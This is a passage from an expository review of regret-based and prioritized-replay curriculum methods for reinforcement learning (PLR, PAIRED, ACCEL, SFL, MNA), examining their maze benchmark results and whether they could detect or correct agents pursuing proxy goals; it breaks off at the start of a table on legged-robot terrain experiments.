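Jiang and colleagues hypothesized that prediction errors would produce a useful curriculum when rewards are rare because the largest errors should come from levels at the edge of the agent's ability, where it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Errors should be small both in levels that are far too hard, where the agent always fails and V soon learns to predict failure, and in levels the agent has mastered, where V learns to predict success. As the agent improves, the levels with the largest errors should become harder.

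They tested the hypothesis in MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds with explicit difficulty grades. In one environment, the agent has to cross one to four rooms to reach a goal. In the other two, it has to unlock a door to reach an object, and the harder levels hide the key under a box or block the door with a ball. PLR had no access to the grades. The researchers plotted three training runs in each environment, and the replay probability gradually moved from easier levels to harder ones. In the hardest environment, this shift began only after about 4,000 updates to the agent.

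With PLR, final test returns rose from 0.53 to 0.85 in the easier of the two locked-door environments and from 0.65 to 0.73 in the harder one. In the harder environment, an agent trained with PLR on 6,000 levels also beat an agent trained with uniform sampling on the full set of roughly four billion. In the environment with one to four rooms, PLR also moved from easy levels to hard ones, but the final return barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.81, so a curriculum of rising difficulty didn't guarantee a better agent. There is no comparable evidence from Procgen, whose levels aren't graded by difficulty.

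A second explanation for the Procgen gains is that PLR makes it harder to memorize levels. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, repeated the easy Procgen experiments and trained a simple classifier to identify which of the 200 training levels the agent was playing from its internal representation. The classifier's accuracy was 49% after uniform sampling and 35% after sampling by prediction error, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. (*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), an earlier version of the analysis, gives 34% instead of 35%.) To predict returns perfectly in every training level, a network often has to recognize the level. PLR mostly stops choosing a level when its prediction error becomes very small, which limits this kind of overfitting.

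The same experiments show why a small gap between training and test scores can be misleading. Garcin and colleagues tried a sampling rule that directly favoured levels the classifier found hard to identify. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 19% and produced the smallest gap of all the rules, but also the worst test scores, because the agents had learned less in training. Sampling by prediction error gave a better balance, although it failed to improve test scores in 3 of the 16 games.

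### Why the benchmark cannot reveal a proxy goal

Procgen's test levels are new to the agent, but they come from the same generator as the training levels, so the walls, enemies and backgrounds change while the rules for placing objects stay the same. In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of every training and test level. An agent whose only goal is to move right can get a perfect score on both. When PLR raised the hard CoinRun score from 4.5 to 6.8, the agents had clearly become better at getting past obstacles, but they could have been running toward either the coin or the end of the level.

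The argument applies to any proxy. Because both sets of levels come from one generator, α is the same for training and testing. If α is zero, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no return in either set. If α is one in a thousand, a test on 100 levels has about a 10% chance of including a distinguishing level. If the best return in a level is 1, failing that level would lower the average by at most 0.01, which a researcher would probably attribute to chance.

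Randomizing a feature of the levels rules out only the proxy goals that depend on that feature. The original Maze game puts the cheese in a random place, so a mouse that always went to one corner would do badly in training. But a mouse could learn to seek the cheese's colour and ignore its shape, and still do well in both the training and test mazes. Langosco and colleagues describe Procgen as a test of generalization within one distribution of levels, which is why they had to alter the games to show that agents had learned the wrong goals. PLR's benchmark scores are therefore evidence of how well agents handle new layouts, but not of which goal they learned.

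### What PLR might do with a rare distinguishing level

PLR could still affect the agent's goal if its training set happened to include a distinguishing level. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, so the claim rests on reasoning from their formulas.

Suppose a skilled mouse always runs to the corner, where the cheese is in 199 of its 200 training mazes. In the other maze, the cheese is somewhere else within reach. (If only one maze in a thousand is like this, a random set of 200 has about an 18% chance of containing any, and PLR cannot create one.) Early in training, the odd maze would not stand out, because the mouse's returns are hard to predict in every maze. Once the mouse can navigate, prediction errors become small in the ordinary mazes but not in the odd one, where V also predicts a return close to 1 but the mouse reaches the corner and gets nothing.

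PLR could work very well here. If the odd maze has the highest score of the 200, even by a small margin, it takes up about 90% of the episodes. Because the policy is partly random, the mouse might sometimes wander into the cheese. Its returns would then switch between 0 and 1, V's predictions would remain inaccurate, and the maze would stay near the top of the ranking until the mouse reached the cheese reliably.

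But the score can miss much of the error if the value function has learned the proxy. The score compares successive predictions, and if V stays close to 1 while the mouse waits in the corner, each prediction agrees with the next. V could plausibly stay this high, since Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun critic assigned a high value to the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. Suppose V equals 1 throughout an episode of 128 steps and the mouse never finds the cheese. The only large mismatch comes at the end, when the episode stops without a reward, and with λ at 0.95 it mostly affects the last few dozen steps. The score is then about 0.17, although the prediction was wrong by 1 at every step. Some training software treats a time limit as an interruption and fills in V's estimate of the reward that would have followed. Even the final mismatch then disappears, and the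 score is only about 0.02, which might not stand out from the scores of ordinary mazes.

V could also learn to predict the failure before the mouse learns to avoid it. V estimates the return of the current policy, not the best possible return, so after enough visits to the odd maze it may correctly predict that this mouse will get nothing there. This is especially likely if the network can recognize individual training mazes, as the results of Garcin and colleagues suggest. The score then falls close to zero, as it did for maze D in the example, while the mouse's regret remains close to 1. PLR would then treat an easy maze in which the mouse pursues the wrong goal like a maze that is too hard for it. A later variant, robust PLR, scores levels by estimated regret instead.

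If the odd maze drops down the ranking for either reason, the staleness term will still bring it back occasionally. But that term controls only a tenth of episodes, spread over all 200 mazes, so the odd maze would come up in about 0.05% of episodes, compared with 0.5% under uniform sampling. For training on an unlimited supply of levels, Jiang and colleagues used a fixed-size buffer, in which a new level with a higher score can replace the stored level least likely to be replayed. A low score could therefore remove the odd maze from the buffer. Either way, the mouse would get less practice in the one maze that could correct its goal than it would without a curriculum.

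## Benchmark experiments on generating mazes: PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL

PLR can only choose among levels that a generator produces, and the prediction errors it uses to score them can be small in a maze where the agent does far worse than it could. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers developed three methods that instead look for levels where this shortfall, called regret, is high. PAIRED trains a neural network to build such levels, robust PLR selects them from random levels, and ACCEL makes small edits to levels that already had high estimated regret. The main experiments measured how often the trained agents reached the goal in mazes they had never seen.

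### How PAIRED builds a maze

Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) together with the general idea of UED. PAIRED trains three networks at the same time. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train, the antagonist is a second agent that plays the same mazes, and the adversary builds the mazes.

Each maze is a 15-by-15 grid with a border of walls, which leaves 169 squares to fill. The adversary starts with an empty grid and sees all of it. It places the agent's starting position, then the goal, and then spends 50 steps placing walls. Placing a wall on an occupied square does nothing, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls. The two agents see only a five-by-five patch at a time, so they have to explore to find the goal, and their networks have a memory to help them explore.

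Both agents play the maze several times. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

$$\hat G \;=\; \max_i U(\tau^A_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U(\tau^P_j).$$

Here U is the return from a single run, the τ^A are the antagonist's runs, and the τ^P are the protagonist's n runs. The antagonist's best run is used as an estimate of the best achievable return, which therefore doesn't have to be calculated. In the basic algorithm, the antagonist also tries to widen this gap, while the protagonist tries to close it. Dennis and colleagues tried giving both agents the ordinary reward for reaching the goal instead, and these agents learned to solve longer mazes. They suspect that regret is a noisy reward for an agent because it depends partly on how well the other agent happens to play.

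An agent that reaches the goal in M steps, out of a maximum of T, earns 1 − 0.9M/T, and one that never reaches it earns 0. These examples assume that T is 250 and that there is no discounting. In a trivial maze, the goal is five steps away and both agents walk straight to it. In a hard but solvable maze, the antagonist's best run takes 100 steps, while the protagonist finds the goal in only one of four runs, after 150 steps. In an impossible maze, walls surround the goal. The last column shows the protagonist's average return with a minus sign, which is the reward of an adversary that only tries to minimize that return.

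| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | PAIRED adversary's reward | Hostile adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hostile adversary gets the most reward by building the impossible maze, but PAIRED's adversary gets none for it because the antagonist fails too. PAIRED's adversary gets the most reward from the easiest mazes that the protagonist can't yet solve, because the antagonist's return is higher when it reaches the goal in fewer steps. If the antagonist reached the goal in 20 steps in a maze where the protagonist always failed, the gap between their returns would be 0.93. Once the protagonist learns to solve these mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones to get a reward.

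This incentive works only if the adversary produces some solvable mazes to begin with. In an alternative design, the adversary filled in the grid one square at a time. The agents then solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 in the design above. Dennis and colleagues think an untrained adversary of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes. Neither agent can learn anything in them, and a constant reward of zero gives the adversary no information about how to improve.

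The estimate can also be lower than the true regret. If the shortest route through the hard maze takes 60 steps, the best possible return is 0.78 and the true regret is 0.67, compared with the estimate of 0.52. If the antagonist had also failed in every run, the adversary would have received no reward for a solvable maze.

### The guarantee at equilibrium

PAIRED comes with a mathematical guarantee about what the protagonist learns if training settles into a Nash equilibrium. This is a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues also assume that the adversary and the antagonist could not do better by changing their strategies together. Under these two assumptions, the protagonist's policy makes its worst-case regret as small as possible:

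$$\pi^P \in \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\, G(\pi;\theta).$$

The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as one player. Whatever this player gains, the protagonist loses, so the game is zero-sum. By the minimax theorem, the protagonist's equilibrium strategy therefore also minimizes its worst-case loss.

The assumption about joint changes matters a great deal for proxy goals. For example, the protagonist and antagonist could be identical mice that navigate perfectly and always run to the corner, where the adversary always puts the cheese. Neither mouse can improve, because both already get the best possible return. The adversary can't gain by moving the cheese either, because both mice would miss it and the gap between their returns would still be zero. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the protagonist has learned the wrong goal. The adversary and antagonist could escape it only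 if the adversary moved the cheese and the antagonist went to fetch it.

Without the joint assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. The two mice meet this condition because they always tie. The maze experiments included two variants of PAIRED in which no single agent was always the antagonist, which made it harder for the adversary and the antagonist to coordinate. Both did worse than the original, although they still outperformed domain randomization and the hostile adversary on the difficult test mazes.

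Dennis and colleagues show that if some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, then any policy that minimizes worst-case regret does too. This holds for tasks with a clear notion of success, provided the worst success is better than the best failure by more than the spread of returns within either group. A policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret of at least the difference between the worst success and the best failure, while the policy that always succeeds where possible never has a regret that large. Cheese in the Corner fits this condition, since every success earns between 0.88 and 1 and every failure earns 0. Strictly speaking, the mazes used to test PAIRED do not, because a very slow success earns barely more than 0.1.

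Maximizing average return offers no such protection. In one of their examples, a cautious policy earns 75 in each of five levels, which counts as success, while a riskier policy earns 100 in four levels and 0 in the fifth. The risky policy has the higher average return, 80 to 75, but its worst-case regret is 100, compared with 25 for the cautious one. The theorem assumes, however, that a policy either succeeds or fails in a given level. If an agent picked at random for every run from five risky policies, each failing in a different level, its worst-case expected regret would be only 20, yet it would still fail a fifth of the time.

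None of this shows that training reaches an equilibrium. The three networks learn by small adjustments, each reacting to the others, and may never converge. The guarantee also covers only levels the adversary can build.

### Robust PLR: learning only from replayed levels

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) extended this theory to PLR. It describes a level buffer as a second kind of adversary, which selects difficult levels instead of building them. Random generation followed by good selection can then serve the same purpose as PAIRED's trained adversary. But the original PLR does not meet the guarantee, because its score is not an estimate of regret and the agent also learns from new levels that have not been selected.

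Robust PLR, written PLR⊥, mixes replayed levels with new ones, as the original PLR does, but the agent learns only from the replayed ones. The algorithm uses the agent's result on a new level only to decide whether to store that level. With a replay probability of one half, the agent learns nothing from about half of its experience.

This could help because an agent that learns from both replayed and random levels tries to maximize its return over the whole mixture, so it may sacrifice some return in high-regret levels to do better in random ones. Let p be the share of learning that comes from replayed levels. Jiang and colleagues show that, at equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the smallest possible value by at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), where B⁻ and B⁺ are the lowest and highest possible returns. If returns range from 0 to 1 and p is one half, this bound is 1, which is uninformative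 because regret can't be greater than 1 anyway. If p is 0.95, the bound is 0.1. In robust PLR, all learning comes from replayed levels, so p is effectively 1 and the bound is 0.

They also constructed an example in which random levels do real damage. With p at one half, it has four possible policies and a very large number of levels:

| Policy | Return in level 1 | Return in level 2 | Return in every other level |
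|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | just over 0.5 | 0 | just over 0.25 |
| D | 0 | just over 0.5 | just over 0.25 |

Levels 1 and 2 have the highest regret, so the buffer replays them equally often. If the other half of training consists of random levels, A and B earn about 0.25 on average, while C and D earn slightly more. The agent therefore alternates between C and D, and its regret in levels 1 and 2 is almost 0.75. If it learned only from replayed levels, A and B would earn 0.5 and C and D only about 0.25. The agent would then alternate between A and B, which would reduce its worst-case regret to 0.5, the lowest possible in this example.

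The theory assumes that the buffer always supplies the highest-regret levels. In the maze experiments, the buffer held 4,000 levels ranked by estimated scores, and the staleness coefficient was 0.3. Jiang and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only at equilibrium, that there is no proof training reaches equilibrium, and that the method depends completely on which levels the generator proposes.

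### Two estimates of regret

Robust PLR has no antagonist, so it estimates regret from the agent's own returns and its value function V. Jiang and colleagues use two formulas. Positive value loss starts from the same sums of prediction errors A_t as the original PLR score, but it replaces negative sums with zero:

$$S_{\text{PVL}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\max(A_t,\,0).$$

Only results better than V predicted raise this score. The idea is that the agent can still improve on a level where it has just outperformed that prediction.

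Maximum Monte Carlo compares V with the highest return R_max that the agent has ever achieved in the level:

$$S_{\text{MaxMC}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\bigr).$$

If R_max is the best possible return and V correctly predicts the return the agent will get, this formula gives the regret averaged over the situations in the episode. An old success still counts even if the agent has not repeated it.

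The four mazes from the earlier PLR example show how much the choice of formula matters. As before, V predicts the same return throughout each episode, and γ and λ are both 1. Suppose also that the mouse has reached the cheese at least once in every maze, earning a return of 1.

| Maze | Predicted return | Latest return | Original PLR score | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
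| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 |

Maze D, where the mouse almost always fails and V has learned to predict failure, moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top under maximum Monte Carlo. If the mouse had never found the cheese there, R_max would be 0 and the score would be slightly negative, just as for an impossible maze. Positive value loss gives D a score of zero in both cases, unless the mouse succeeds in the latest episode. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that positive value loss is highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, and later researchers have questioned how well either formula tracks regret.

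The researchers estimated regret with maximum Monte Carlo in the mazes and with positive value loss in a separate car-racing task. They treated the choice of estimator as a setting to tune.

### ACCEL: editing levels that scored well

A random generator rarely produces a complex maze, and it becomes less likely to produce a useful one as the agent improves. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues proposed ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which builds on the useful levels that robust PLR has already found.

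In the maze version, ACCEL starts with rooms that contain only the agent and the goal. After the agent learns from a replayed level, the algorithm makes a few random edits to a copy of it, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal. The agent then plays the edited level without learning from it. If the agent's positive value loss on the edited level is high enough, that level goes into the buffer and can be edited again later. Levels that are too easy or too hard tend to drop out of the buffer, and the mazes become complicated over many rounds of small edits.

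ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so a small edit to a useful level often produces another useful one. The researchers illustrated this with three edited versions of one maze. The agent's first view is similar in all three, but the agent has to take a different route to the goal in each. They also traced one maze through 63 generations. Versions of the agent saved early in training could solve the maze's earlier forms, but only later versions did well in the final one.

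ACCEL's advantage seems to come from editing levels. In a shorter experiment, ACCEL solved 79% of runs on the test mazes. When the researchers replaced the edits with an equal number of new random levels, the figure fell to 58%. An editor trained to maximize positive value loss reached 74%, so random edits did at least as well. Starting with simple levels mattered less in mazes, where ACCEL did almost as well with random levels as with empty rooms, but it helped considerably in a task that involved walking over rough ground.

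One risk is that the buffer fills up with closely related levels. In a small grid world with lava, a larger share of the highest-scoring levels came from just ten ancestors when the buffer was smaller and received no new random levels. Agents trained this way also did worse on test levels.

### Results in unfamiliar mazes

All the studies trained agents on 15-by-15 grids and tested them without further learning. The difficult tests included several hand-designed mazes. 16 Rooms is a series of rooms that the agent has to pass through, Labyrinth is a spiral, and Maze has branches with dead ends that force the agent to turn back.

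In the original PAIRED experiments, five agents per method made 10 attempts at each test maze. PAIRED agents solved the maze named Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and the one named Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a hostile adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and those trained with domain randomization solved neither. Jiang and colleagues later pointed out that the comparison was uneven, because domain randomization could place only up to 25 walls while PAIRED could place up to 50. When they allowed both methods 50 walls, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization.

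The main robust PLR experiment used 25 walls for every method. After 250 million training steps, the mean return over eight test mazes was 0.4 for domain randomization, 0.2 for PAIRED, 0.5 for the original PLR and 0.6 for robust PLR. Robust PLR reached 0.7 after 500 million steps, when it had updated the agent as many times as the original PLR had in 250 million. With equal numbers of updates, robust PLR was significantly better than the original, so training the agent only on selected levels did help. Combining PAIRED's adversary with a replay buffer raised the mean return from 0.2 to 0.4.

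These results depend heavily on the number of walls. With 50 walls, agents trained with domain randomization or any of the replay methods solved most of the test mazes on nearly every attempt after about 500 million steps. Jiang and colleagues focused on the 25-wall setting because the methods differed little in the easier 50-wall one. That is reasonable for comparing curricula, but training on random mazes with more walls removed most of the benefit of using a curriculum. They also tuned their settings on three of the eight test mazes (16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze), so the scores may be slightly optimistic.

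PAIRED's adversary was also hard to train in other settings. In the car-racing task, it found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the protagonist, and the protagonist eventually could no longer drive even simple tracks. PAIRED scored an average of 19 on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, compared with 341 for domain randomization and 534 for robust PLR. A 250-million-step maze run took about 160 hours with PAIRED, 100 with PLR and 40 with domain randomization.

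In the ACCEL experiments, domain randomization and robust PLR used a generator that placed between 0 and 60 walls. Each method had five training runs, and each trained agent attempted every test maze 100 times. The table gives selected solve rates, and its ACCEL results come from runs that started with empty rooms.

| Test maze | Domain randomization | PAIRED | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
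| 16 Rooms | 87% | 63% | 95% | 100% |
| Four Rooms | 77% | 46% | 64% | 72% |
| Labyrinth | 45% | 45% | 55% | 86% |
| Maze | 43% | 2% | 54% | 72% |
| PerfectMaze | 45% | 32% | 62% | 93% |
| Mean of all 12 test mazes | 62% | 39% | 71% | 90% |

ACCEL's overall advantage over robust PLR was statistically significant, but with only five runs, the results for individual mazes are uncertain. Its 72% success rate in Maze, for example, has a standard error of 24 percentage points. The PAIRED column is less reliable than the others. Parker-Holder and colleagues say they took these figures from the earlier robust PLR study, but they don't match that study's published 25-wall results. PAIRED's success rate in a second version of 16 Rooms is 53%, while the earlier study lists a mean return of 0.0. The figures may come from the earlier study's 50-wall experiments.

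The largest tests used randomly generated mazes with far longer routes than any in training. In mazes of 51 by 51 squares, where an episode could last more than 5,000 steps, ACCEL agents succeeded in 53% of attempts and robust PLR agents in 25%, while the other methods failed. In mazes of 101 by 101 squares, ACCEL agents succeeded in 8% of attempts, and robust PLR and domain randomization agents in 4% each.

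Like the Procgen scores, these results from 2020 to 2022 are now mainly of historical interest.

### Why a high solve rate does not identify the goal

In all of these mazes, the goal's position is a parameter of the level. Domain randomization places the goal at random, PAIRED's adversary chooses a square for it, and ACCEL's edits can move it. A particular corner square holds the goal in only about one random maze in 169. For the proxy "go to that corner", α is therefore close to 1 even under domain randomization, and an agent that learned this proxy would fail on almost every training level. A higher solve rate for ACCEL can't mean that it corrected a tendency to go to the corner, since agents trained with domain randomization had no reason to learn one.

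The experiments were designed to test navigation, and the agents learned strategies for it. The most successful agents in the large mazes approximately followed the wall on their left, while robust PLR agents in the earlier study followed the wall on their right. In a maze whose walls are all connected, following one wall eventually leads past every reachable square, including the goal. Because the episode ends when the agent touches the goal, a wall-following agent that isn't pursuing the goal could still have a high solve rate.

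A failed run is just as hard to interpret, because the agents see only a small part of the maze. An agent that never reaches the goal may not have found it, which would be a capability failure. The test mazes have no competing target, such as an empty corner where the goal used to be, and the goal looks the same as in training. The solve rates therefore can't show whether an agent prefers a location, a colour or a shape.

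An experiment like Maze I, but with the goal outside the corner in a few training mazes, would be a better test. The methods' designs suggest how each might handle these exceptions. PAIRED's adversary would get no reward for creating them while both agents headed for the corner, like the two mice above. Robust PLR, like the original PLR, would depend on its generator to produce one. ACCEL could create one by moving the goal and, if that maze scored highly, make many more by editing its walls.

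## Later studies that question regret scores and curriculum gains

Robust PLR and ACCEL select levels by estimated regret, so they depend on that estimate being accurate. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) compared the two usual estimators with how often an agent succeeds and found that neither reliably tracked regret. Other researchers have since proposed new scores and asked whether curriculum gains come from choosing levels well or from something simpler.

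### What the usual estimates track

The comparison used JaxNav, in which a simulated robot steers around obstacles to a goal. The robot knows the direction of the goal but senses its surroundings only through simulated laser range readings. Rutherford and colleagues took their best agent trained with PLR and maximum Monte Carlo, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over the full range of success rates. They then reran the agent on these levels and compared its success rate p with each estimator's score.

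If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, an agent that solves a solvable level with probability p has a regret of 1 − p, because the best possible expected return is 1. A good estimate of regret should therefore fall as the success rate rises, but Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly. Positive value loss tended to be a little higher in levels that the agent solved only sometimes, but it varied so much that levels the agent had mastered often scored just as high.

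Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function V is the cause. Both estimators depend on V, which is often wrong because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. Their analysis covers one trained agent in one environment, and V may be more accurate in Cheese in the Corner, where the mouse sees the whole maze. But the level buffers also contained mostly mastered levels. Averaged over training, agents' success rate was about 85% on the levels that PLR stored and about 95% on those that ACCEL stored.

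Regret itself worked better than the estimates of it. The researchers built an idealized method that sampled only solvable levels and ranked them by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. With a single robot, it was the only method to match their new method on both hand-designed and worst-case levels. Without the restriction to solvable levels, it performed poorly because it favoured impossible levels, where p is always zero.

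### Learnability

The new method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), prioritizes levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. It scores each level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. Here p measures how often the agent gets a successful run to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much room it has to improve.

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Regret, if the level is solvable |
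|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

SFL regularly draws random levels, 5,000 by default, and runs the current agent on each for 2,000 steps without learning. It keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability. Until the next search, half of the agent's training levels come from this set and half are new random ones. In JaxNav, the researchers kept only the 100 most learnable levels and left out the random ones. The extra runs add little time there because a graphics processor can simulate thousands of levels in parallel, but they could add a lot in a slower simulator.

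Hand-designed test levels are few and somewhat arbitrary, so Rutherford and colleagues also devised a worst-case test. They run the agent 10 times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels and select the levels where it did worst, for example the bottom 1%. They then run the agent again on only those levels and report its success rate, a measure called conditional value at risk. The second set of runs corrects for bad luck in the first. If an agent's true success rate were 50% on every level, its success rate on the worst 1% would appear to be only about 9% after the first 10 runs.

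With a single robot in JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success rates, but SFL did better on the worst levels. In MiniGrid mazes, most methods also performed similarly on the hand-designed tests, but SFL was significantly better on the worst-case test. That advantage disappeared when the test mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60. With four robots in the same level, PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization, and SFL outperformed all of them.

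Part of the benefit comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves. Scoring all the remaining levels equally did worse than scoring them by p(1 − p), but still beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav.

### A level the agent never solves

Leaving out levels that the agent never solves makes sense if most of them are impossible, but it can also remove levels that expose a proxy goal. If the cheese is reachable but away from the corner, a skilled corner-seeking mouse has a regret close to 1. Because the mouse never succeeds, the maze's learnability is zero, as it would be if walls sealed off the cheese.

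SFL would not select this maze. With the default settings, half of the training levels are random, so the mouse would meet such mazes about half as often as under domain randomization. With the JaxNav settings, it would not train on them at all. These are inferences from the formula. Rutherford and colleagues did not look for proxy goals, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not include learnability in their direct test.

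The prediction changes if the mouse occasionally reaches the cheese. At a success rate of 0.1, the maze has a learnability of 0.09, compared with about 0.01 for an ordinary maze that the mouse solves 99% of the time, so SFL would rank it far above the ordinary mazes. This would hold even if V had learned the proxy, because SFL counts actual successes. Learnability might therefore work well early in training, before the mouse consistently goes to the corner. At a success rate of 0.01, however, SFL could easily miss the maze. A search of 2,000 steps leaves time for about 15 failed episodes of 128 steps, and the mouse has an 86% chance of failing all of them.

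A similar problem came up in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, where a language model writes new levels for a survival game and gives each one its own goal. The game also gives easy rewards for actions such as eating and gathering materials. Without a further incentive, agents collected these rewards and ignored the level's goal, so a low success rate could mean either that the level was too hard or that the agent wasn't pursuing its goal. The researchers added a large bonus for reaching the goal. Such a bonus would not fix the mouse's problem, since the cheese is already its only source of reward.

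### Scoring runs that go worse than expected

Positive value loss rises when a run goes better than V predicted, which is an odd way to look for levels where the agent does badly. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a score called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), which rises when the agent's prospects get worse during a run. Starting from step t, let W_k be the reward from the next k steps plus the return that V predicts from there on:

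$$W_k = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}).$$

The regret estimate over n steps is the highest of these forecasts minus the last one:

$$\hat G_t^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le k \le n} W_k \;-\; W_n .$$

If V is accurate and the environment is deterministic, the best policy can do at least as well as the highest forecast, since it could follow the agent to that point and continue from there as the agent usually does. The last forecast serves as the estimate of what the agent will actually get. MNA averages these estimates over all n, giving less weight to longer stretches, and then over all steps of the run.

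For example, suppose V predicts a return of 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after the mouse enters a promising passage, and 0.2 one step later, when the passage turns out to be a dead end. With no rewards and no discounting, the two-step estimate from the start is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Positive value loss over the same two steps is zero, because the drop in predicted return outweighs the earlier rise.

If V is too high, MNA can be high in an impossible maze, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. As with learnability, solvable levels that the agent has not yet solved also score zero, so a mouse that always goes to the corner would again get no extra practice in the mazes it needs.

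The researchers tested MNA in ordinary mazes and in mazes with a key and a locked door. In all but a small share of random mazes with a door, the agent can ignore the key and walk around the door, but all the test mazes require it to fetch the key and unlock the door. The table gives mean solve rates over eight test mazes, with eight training runs per method.

| Method and score | Ordinary mazes | Mazes with a key |
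|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% |
| SFL, learnability | 88% | 68% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% |

Changing the score made a moderate difference in ordinary mazes, but in mazes with a key it raised PLR's solve rate from 3% to 84%. With either of the older scores, PLR did much worse than random sampling, so a poor score can be worse than none when the important levels are rare. PAIRED also did extremely badly in these mazes. Mead and colleagues explain that the antagonist is as unlikely as the protagonist to have learned to use a key, so the adversary gets no reward for a maze that requires one, as with the two corner-seeking mice.

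In Sokoban, however, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, MNA did worse than maximum Monte Carlo. ACCEL solved 51% of test levels with maximum Monte Carlo and 21% with MNA, while SFL solved 2%. Mead and colleagues suggest that many of the solvable random levels in Sokoban are already difficult, so there is less to gain from selecting levels for difficulty.

### Building the maze as the agent explores

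Mead and colleagues combined MNA with a new kind of level generator, DEGen. A generator like PAIRED's places dozens of walls and then receives one reward for the whole maze, so it is hard to learn which walls affected the reward. DEGen fills in each square only when it comes into the agent's view, which avoids wasted work on squares the agent never sees. It also receives a share of the score after each part of the run, so it gets more frequent feedback.

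DEGen with MNA solved 96% of the ordinary test mazes and 93% of those with a key. A generator that used the same score but built the whole maze in advance solved only 34% and 8%. The advantage over replay methods depended on the size of the training mazes:

| Method, all with MNA | 13 by 13 | 17 by 17 | 21 by 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL | 90% | 57% | 31% |
| DEGen | 93% | 78% | 80% |

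All three methods use MNA, so the widening gap shows the benefit of the generator. Mead and colleagues did not report the older scores at the larger sizes, so we don't know whether MNA's advantage grows with maze size. They also used half as many training updates at those sizes, and DEGen took about four times as long to train as the replay methods.

DEGen depends on the agent having a limited view. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse sees the whole maze from the first step, so the generator would have to build it all in advance and would lose its more frequent feedback.

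MNA and the older estimators also depend on V staying accurate throughout training. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* examines this in physics tasks, not mazes. In the most complex tasks, PLR's scores stayed high although agents rarely solved the levels, and V became worse at distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones. Two changes to the learning algorithm, one of which limited the size of the network's parameters, improved performance without changing the rule for choosing levels. They also helped with domain randomization, so the curriculum isn't always the cause of a disappointing result.

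### Is it the curriculum or the easy levels?

ACCEL starts with very simple levels, which might help an agent regardless of how the method chooses later ones. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested this with simulated four-legged robots learning to walk over rough ground. They compared 14 ways of choosing levels on five robots, with five training runs for each combination. Every method had the same number of training steps on a given robot.

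Eight numbers describe each terrain, including its slope, stair height and gap width. A difficulty setting scales the terrain from flat ground at 0 to its full form at 1. Two control methods used random terrains without scoring or replay. The "easy" control set every terrain to difficulty 0.1, as ACCEL does with its starting levels, and the "mixed" control picked a random difficulty for each terrain. The benchmark also included a standard robotics curriculum, which makes a terrain harder when the robot succeeds on it at least half the time and easier when the robot doesn't get far enough.

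The table gives success rates for three of the robots. The first number in each cell is for random terrains at difficulty 0.25, and the second is for terrain types that no method trained on, such as plain staircases and trenches.

| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Barkour |
|---|---|---|---|
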